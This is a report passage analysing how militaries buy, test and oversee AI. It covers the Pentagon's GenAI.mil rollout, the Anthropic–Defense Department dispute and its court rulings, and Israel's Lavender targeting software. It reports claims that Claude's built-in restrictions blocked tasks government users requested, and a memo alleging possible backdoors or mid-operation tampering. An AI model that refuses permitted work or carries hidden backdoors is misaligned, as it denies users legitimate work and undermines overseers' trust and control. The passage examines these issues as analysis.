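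Under Secretary Emil Michael said that 80,000 people in the department used commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million did by June 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, puts the June figure at about 43 percent of the workforce. Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily users", which would be a much stronger claim, but Rogelberg's account of Michael's remarks does not support "daily". By late September, GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. About half a million were "power users" (Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

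*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on February 9, 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that staff got both ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31. That 203-day wait is far longer than the 30 days that Hegseth's January strategy allows between a model's public release and its arrival with troops. Adding a supplier may take longer than updating a model already on the site. But *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions "months of security testing", so at least one check still took longer than 30 days.

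### Who tests a model

The fullest public account of this testing is in Judge Rita Lin's ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). It covers only Anthropic's model, Claude.

Oversight starts with the developer. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human intentions and adds safeguards to the commercial version that can detect harmful requests and sometimes block them. Defense users get a separate version, Claude Gov, whose weaker monitor gives each request a risk score but cannot intervene. The company knows a great deal about how its model fails in general but much less about any particular military task.

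In June 2025, the government cleared Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work under both FedRAMP, its program for approving cloud services, and the department's own security levels. The department also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving the company a Top Secret clearance. ChatGPT is likewise approved for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, according to Oliverio (2026) in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*.

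Before the department uses a new Claude model, cloud companies and the department run their own evaluations. They give the model requests that resemble real work and compare its answers with people's answers and the model's baseline results. Anthropic neither conducts nor supervises these tests. This account comes from a declaration by Anthropic that the government did not rebut. Lin's summary of the declaration includes neither a passing score nor the name of the office responsible.

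CDAO writes the Defense Department's guidance on testing AI. According to GAO, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation intends to work with agencies and companies on security evaluations. Its role, if any, in approving the models on GenAI.mil is unclear. Officials at the center's parent agency told GAO that well-defined, universal tests do not exist yet because AI services vary so much.

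The last test of these models is everyday use. Michael said a report to Congress that once took 200 hours of staff time could take five hours with AI. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. That is encouraging, but the team was judging its own work, and Rogelberg found little evidence either way about quality.

### What network approval leaves out

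Suppose an officer pastes engineering reports on 40 bridges into an approved model and asks which ones can carry a 60-ton tank. The model gets 38 right but misreads the weight limit on two, so a tank could be sent across a bridge that can't hold it. The security approval doesn't prevent this kind of error because it covers data leaks and intrusions, not the accuracy of the model's answers.

Testing the model for this task would require reports like these, answers checked by engineers, and officers working at their usual pace. The officers might stop reading the original reports once the first dozen answers proved correct.

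If 2 million people each ask one question a week and 1 percent of the answers contain a serious error, the department gets 20,000 of them a week. Most would be harmless or easy to spot, and people make mistakes too, but the department would need to know which tasks the others occur in. Teams writing reports to Congress would have plenty of time to check for errors, since a team that spent 20 hours checking a five-hour draft would still save 175 hours. The checking would be worthwhile because legislators rely on those reports to oversee the department.

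A deployed Claude model does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. This helps testers because a test result stays valid until the department switches models, as long as users keep giving the model the same kind of work.

### The terms each side wanted

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a repost of an order by Lin. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for defense users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

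When Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in the fall of 2025, the department asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Michael that he thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

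Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either rule. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could hardly plan an operation that depended on getting an exception by phone.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today’s technology can safely and reliably do."

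### Two laws and two courts

On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war with Iran began the next day, and Claude was running inside the Maven Smart System.

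Hegseth formalized the label on March 3 under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Congress passed the second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, in 2018, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts on March 9.

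| Measure | Court | Ruling | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public orders of February 27 and the Title 10 label | Federal district court in California | Mostly for Anthropic, August 27 | Blocked by the August order |
| Label under the 2018 law | Federal appeals court in Washington | For the government, 2–1, September 25 | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The main justification in the California case was a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

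Lin found that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model. The government backed away from arguing otherwise and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly change a future model before delivery. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the law. She pointed out that on March 4, the day after the formal label, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract: "I think we are very close here." The department remained free to choose another supplier.

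The appeals court in Washington had declined in April to suspend the other label while it considered the case. It cited the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the label. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk, partly because restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. The majority also found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

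Testing could have shown whether the Pentagon's version of Claude would refuse tasks. In the best-known case, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But that agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem. Refusals by one version are weak evidence about another with different safeguards. Lin noted that the government's record did not cover its ability to test each model before use, or why such tests would miss hidden biases. Tests can miss them because nobody can try every request. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description is fair, but it applies equally to the models that would replace Claude.

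On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary instead of Congress's account of the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request.

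Meanwhile, the department planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A new supplier is an even bigger change for testing than a new version. An intelligence cell that had learned which kinds of report Claude summarized badly would have to learn this again for the replacement.

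### Who should set the limits

The government argues that elected leaders should decide on lawful missions and that commanders need tools they can count on, which is also the reasoning behind Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause. Katsas likewise wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from an advocacy group that supported the government in court, Thayer (2026) says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates by reserving control over lawful uses.

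Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. It argued that a company may decline to sell its product for a job the product cannot do safely, and that the developer is well placed to know. This argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, where the company's objection was about reliability. The department could have answered that objection by testing Claude in the realistic conditions that Directive 3000.09 already requires for such weapons. Neither side has published an error rate. The argument is weaker for the surveillance restriction. Testers could measure whether Claude collects too much, but whether the law gives Americans enough protection from AI is a question for Congress.

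Anthropic's restrictions were also a weak check in practice. They existed only in a contract, and the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce the limits through the software. To learn of a violation, it would have had to rely on what the department told it or on a leak.

The dispute may still affect what other suppliers disclose. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had "never raised" such concerns. In the earlier model of fielding decisions, a company that warns that its product is not ready now risks losing much more than one contract. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports a similar argument in the company's request for a rehearing. A supplier can still report an ordinary fault privately without restricting anyone. But when the fault is that a model makes too many mistakes for a certain job, reporting it is close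 to forbidding that use.

### Thirteen purchases and few written lessons

In April 2026 GAO published a review of 13 AI purchases by four parts of the government, covering 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and early 2025. Four of the purchases were military: NGA Maven; an Air Force chatbot called NIPRGPT; the Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared AI infrastructure and testing; and targeting software for a new Army combat vehicle. The sample is not representative of all federal purchases, and GAO looked at the July 2025 agreements only briefly.

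None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned from buying AI, because none of their policies required it. GAO recommended that each agency record these lessons and share them through a common repository, and all four agreed.

Some of the lessons that agencies failed to record were about accuracy. The Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and staff expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They did not write this down, and the agency extended its use of the vendor for another year. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool for detecting signs of suicide risk without documenting why it had fallen short, although the department was buying other tools for similar work.

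Maven officials told GAO that their early contracts lacked the requirements they needed to hold vendors accountable, so they added performance measures to later ones. They also gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. An office choosing a language model could use the same methods if it knew about them.

The type of contract can also prevent testing. The emergency agency used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps draft disaster plans, because a new contract would have taken too long. As a result, it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. Each office on a site shared by 2 million people similarly gets terms that someone else negotiated.

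### Who can see a failure

A model on a classified network could summarize 50 intelligence reports and leave out the only one that mattered, and the analyst who asked for the summary might never know. Anthropic could not discover the error by itself, because it cannot see the department's requests to Claude. The risk scores would not help either, because they flag dangerous requests rather than wrong answers. The company said that, apart from the argument over restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. That may mean the model worked well, or that users did not notice its mistakes or had no easy way to report them.

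The department can see the requests and the answers but not everything that went into the model, as an Air Force respondent complained in GAO's survey on Responsible AI. Congress and the public see less. GAO warns that other transaction agreements can reduce transparency and accountability, and The Intercept had to sue to get records of the Pentagon's dealings with the four companies (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Much of what the public knows about how the department tests Claude came out only because Anthropic also sued.

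A company's staff should not read classified requests without a good reason, but the department could count errors without showing them the text. If cleared experts checked a random 1,000 answers against the original documents and found 20 seriously wrong, they could estimate the rate of serious errors at 2 percent, give or take about one percentage point. CDAO could use its authority over data to collect the totals and send them to the developer and to Congress. A random sample would mostly contain routine office work, so the experts would need a separate one for intelligence summaries and targeting.

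## Israel's targeting software inside military intelligence

Israeli military intelligence builds much of its own targeting software, and its analysts used that software in Gaza to help choose people and buildings to bomb. In the American programs, contractors wrote most of the code, and several agencies shared the testing and use. In Israel, one secret organization did most of this work, which makes it a useful comparison. However, the most detailed evidence comes from anonymous officers, and the military disputes much of their account.

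### A shortage of targets

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence, much as the NSA does for the United States. *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book published under the name "Brigadier General Y.S.", described people as a "bottleneck" because they could not produce enough targets per day. It proposed a "target machine" that could produce tens of thousands, while people still decided whether to attack. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its Hebrew sister site Local Call, identified Y.S. as the commander of Unit 8200.

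The military had already tried to solve the shortage in 2019 by creating a targeting directorate to build up a bank of targets before a war began. *Israel’s Targeting AI*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, describes hundreds of soldiers and analysts who combine drone footage, intercepted calls and records of people's movements. Abraham's *‘A Mass Assassination Factory’* (2023) quotes one of them as saying "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." Wilson's theory predicts this kind of measure because new targets are easy to count.

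Israel first used Fire Factory, which speeds up the planning of air strikes, in combat during its 2021 operations in Gaza, according to IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs. In a 2023 lecture, the colonel in charge of Unit 8200's data science and AI center said that another system had found commanders of Hamas missile squads during the same fighting. It ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, and the staff set the score at which someone became a target.

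Senior officers debated whether AI produced good intelligence, whether its recommendations got enough scrutiny, and whether the focus on AI had weakened the military's intelligence capabilities, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized by The Jerusalem Post. Independent tests could have helped settle the first two questions.

### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures that militants may be using. According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, Lavender gives nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Developers train it on information about known members, and it looks for the same features in everyone else. The commander's book gives examples, including sharing a WhatsApp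 group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving often, though many civilians do the last two in a war. Other software, including a tool called Where's Daddy?, alerts an officer when a marked person enters the family home.

Lavender is harder to test than Maven's image detectors because there may be no reliable record of who belongs to a secret armed group. Testers often have to compare the software's score with an analyst's judgment, which may also be wrong.

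### The officers' account and the military's reply

The war began after a Hamas-led attack killed around 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023. Six intelligence officers who served in the war told +972 that the military had previously bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after officers built a case against each one. During the war, the military allowed such strikes on every member of Hamas's military wing. Intelligence staff had not routinely tracked the junior members, so they turned to Lavender, which at its peak flagged about 37,000 people.

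At first Lavender only assisted analysts. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds confirming that each target was a man, because the military wings have no women.

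The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. A spokesman also said every target needs approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander, UPI (2024) reported.

| Question | Officers' account | Military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that scores people by their likeness to known militants | A database that cross-references intelligence |
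| Is there a target list? | Yes, with about 37,000 names at its peak | No, the database does not list confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Who checks a target? | Often one officer, for about 20 seconds | An analyst, who must verify it independently, and the two officers who approve it |
| How much civilian harm is allowed? | Fixed limits that depend on the target's rank | An individual assessment for each strike |

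The military mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what people did. Both accounts could be accurate if people did not follow the directives. But the IDF's denial that it used any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" clearly conflicts with the lecture in which its own colonel had described something very similar. The lecture is good evidence that the technology existed, but not of how long anyone spent checking a name.

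The officers' dates are also hard to reconcile. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said permission to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war. If both accounts are right, few of those strikes followed the sample check. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 people were attacked by the air force.

More testimony appeared in September 2026 in a documentary based on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. In *‘NAZA’* (2026), Abraham and Szor say they had already published some of these interviews as news reports. Yuval Abraham also wrote the Lavender investigation, so the 24 soldiers may include some of the original six. The officers in the film described a system that drew on thousands of hacked phones, and said the phrase "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, could be enough to trigger a strike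 (Balmer, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, 2026). The army rejected the testimonies (CNA, *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, 2026).

The film's title, *NAZA*, is the military's abbreviation for collateral damage. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* objects that estimating civilian harm before a strike does not prove intent to cause it, since commanders need the estimate to decide whether the harm would be excessive. The objection is fair, but it leaves open how much harm the military allowed and how accurate the estimates were.

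### What 10 percent means for 37,000 names

Taken at face value, a 10 percent error rate among 37,000 people means that 3,700 people were wrongly listed. The rate measures precision, and nobody has reported Lavender's recall.

The sample was fairly small. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300),

or about 3.4 percentage points. The number of wrong names could then plausibly be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000.

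That range is reliable only if the sample represented the whole list. But the senior officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", which added people with lower scores. Suppose the list had 20,000 names when the staff drew their sample, and 10 percent were wrong. If 30 percent of the 17,000 names added later were also wrong, the full list would contain 7,100 wrong names (2,000 + 5,100), or 19 percent, even though the original check was correct.

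The result also depends on who counts as a militant. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defense workers. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the system's training data included such employees. The IDF says the law allows attacks on members of an armed group and on people who directly take part in fighting. If 10 percent of the names had no link to Hamas and another 10 percent were government workers who neither belonged to an armed group nor directly took part in fighting, the staff would still measure 90 percent accuracy. Yet 7,400 of the 37,000 people would not be lawful targets.

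Even a correct name could lead to the wrong person. The senior officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. On several occasions the target was not at home when the bombs fell. Suppose the name is right in 90 percent of cases, the phone is right in 90 percent of those, and the man is at home in 90 percent of the cases where both are right. The chance of hitting a militant is then about 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but checking only the names would still give an accuracy of 90 percent.

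A 20-second check would catch few of these errors, because a son or brother who answers the phone also has a man's voice. In principle, 100 analysts working ten-hour days could have spent 20 minutes on each of 37,000 names in 12 or 13 days. They would have had to put off other work, and one officer who defended the practice said a junior militant was not worth the time.

### Building, using and checking in one organization

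An organization that writes its own software can fix it quickly. All Israel News describes the Studio, an innovation center in Unit 8200 where soldiers develop AI with reservists who work for companies such as Google and Microsoft. If an analyst notices that a tool confuses two men with the same name, the developers may be able to fix the error without a new contract.

The officers describe stronger feedback about the number of targets than about accuracy. The senior officer said superiors demanded, "Bring us more targets." Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mix of too much trust in automation, pressure to approve targets and fatigue. One of Maven's American users described a similar habit of accepting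 whatever the algorithm proposed.

Israeli intelligence measured the software's errors in a sample check, which partly contradicts the prediction that offices like this will seldom measure errors in the field. The Pentagon has published no comparable figure for the Maven Smart System. But Israeli intelligence also chose the sample, decided what counted as correct and judged the result good enough. The army then treated a 10 percent error rate as a reason to check less. An outside tester could have demanded a new sample whenever officers lowered the threshold.

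Lawyers from the Military Advocate General's corps, whose international law department advises on targeting, provided a check from outside the intelligence staff. One officer said the department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for high civilian casualties. Legal advice on how many bystanders a strike may kill does not test whether the software has identified the right man. Israel, like the United States, has not ratified the 1977 treaty that requires weapons reviews, and officials could argue that the treaty would not cover a database because it is not a weapon.

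The advocate general also decides whether to open criminal investigations, and so may have to judge conduct that the corps's own lawyers approved. In August 2026 the military announced its first criminal investigations into troop conduct in the Gaza war, after reviewing 150 incidents, according to AP's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (2026). The investigations concern the killing of a five-year-old girl and her family, and of 15 paramedics. Reviews of single incidents can establish who fired and why, but are less suited to judging a score threshold that affected thousands of people.

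Outsiders have had to assess the software without running it. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), concluded that Lavender violates the law of war. Their analysis can show that the reported procedure was unlawful, but they would need the military's records to establish the actual error rate.

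Other Israeli organizations run military AI too. The commander of the Matzpen unit told Ynet in *Seconds that save lives* that its systems now give headquarters, ground troops, pilots and ships the same data. Such sharing helps forces coordinate, but it can also spread one wrong entry to all of them. In 2025 the Defense Ministry set up an administration for AI and autonomy. This administration is outside Unit 8200 and could test targeting software if the government gave it the access and authority.

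### Microsoft's restriction

Microsoft, a supplier, imposed one of the few public limits on Unit 8200. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store and process vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls (Human Rights Watch, 2025). On September 25 Microsoft's president announced that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit in Israel's Defense Ministry (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft does not allow customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

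Microsoft, like Anthropic, did not know in detail how its military customer used the product. It began a review because journalists had raised concerns. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* quotes Smith as saying that the review covered the company's own business records, not the customer's content. Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could then enforce its terms by switching services off.

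The restriction probably did not end the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of a Dutch data center within days of the first article, and it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A supplier's refusal has less effect when a competitor sells much the same service. The reports do not establish that Lavender ran on Microsoft's cloud.

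### Wartime orders and the institutional home

Before October 2023, Unit 8200 already had similar software and the same secrecy, but the military reserved strikes on family homes for senior commanders. The military then changed its orders. Two officers told +972 that in the first weeks of the war, a strike on a junior militant could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, whereas earlier rules had allowed none. The senior officer recalled that the limit fell from 15 to 5 after a week, which made it hard to attack a house with the whole family inside, and later rose again. The software had the same owner throughout, so its institutional home cannot explain the changes in the limit. The IDF denies setting such limits by category.

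American commanders set much lower limits on expected civilian deaths in the war against ISIS. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that war, said in 2021 that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

Such orders can matter more than accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 strikes each kill the marked man and five civilian bystanders. If 10 percent of the marked men are also civilians, the strikes kill 5,100 civilians. If the software marked only militants, 1,000 strikes would still kill 5,000 civilians. If the error rate stayed at 10 percent but orders held bystander deaths to an average of one per strike, 1,100 civilians would die.

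Software can still increase the number of strikes. In the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, which accuses Israel of genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When he heard that the army lacked that many approved targets, he replied, "I don’t care about targets." After 35 days the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, at least 2.9 times the daily rate in 2014.

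Ben Daniel concludes that AI made killing on this scale possible, but much of the destruction might have happened anyway if Netanyahu was willing to bomb without approved targets. The IDF argues in the Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald that its tools reduced civilian harm. Testing either claim would require knowing how many strikes officers approved because of the software and how many they rejected because of it.

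The institutional home had a clearer effect on how officers carried out their orders. They could lower the score threshold or add 1,200 people to a tracking list without asking anyone outside the organization, and nobody outside could see how many more mistakes these changes caused. The officers said the strikes on junior militants eventually stopped because of American pressure, the destruction of most homes, and the need to save bombs for a possible war in Lebanon, and they did not mention any test showing that Lavender was wrong too often.
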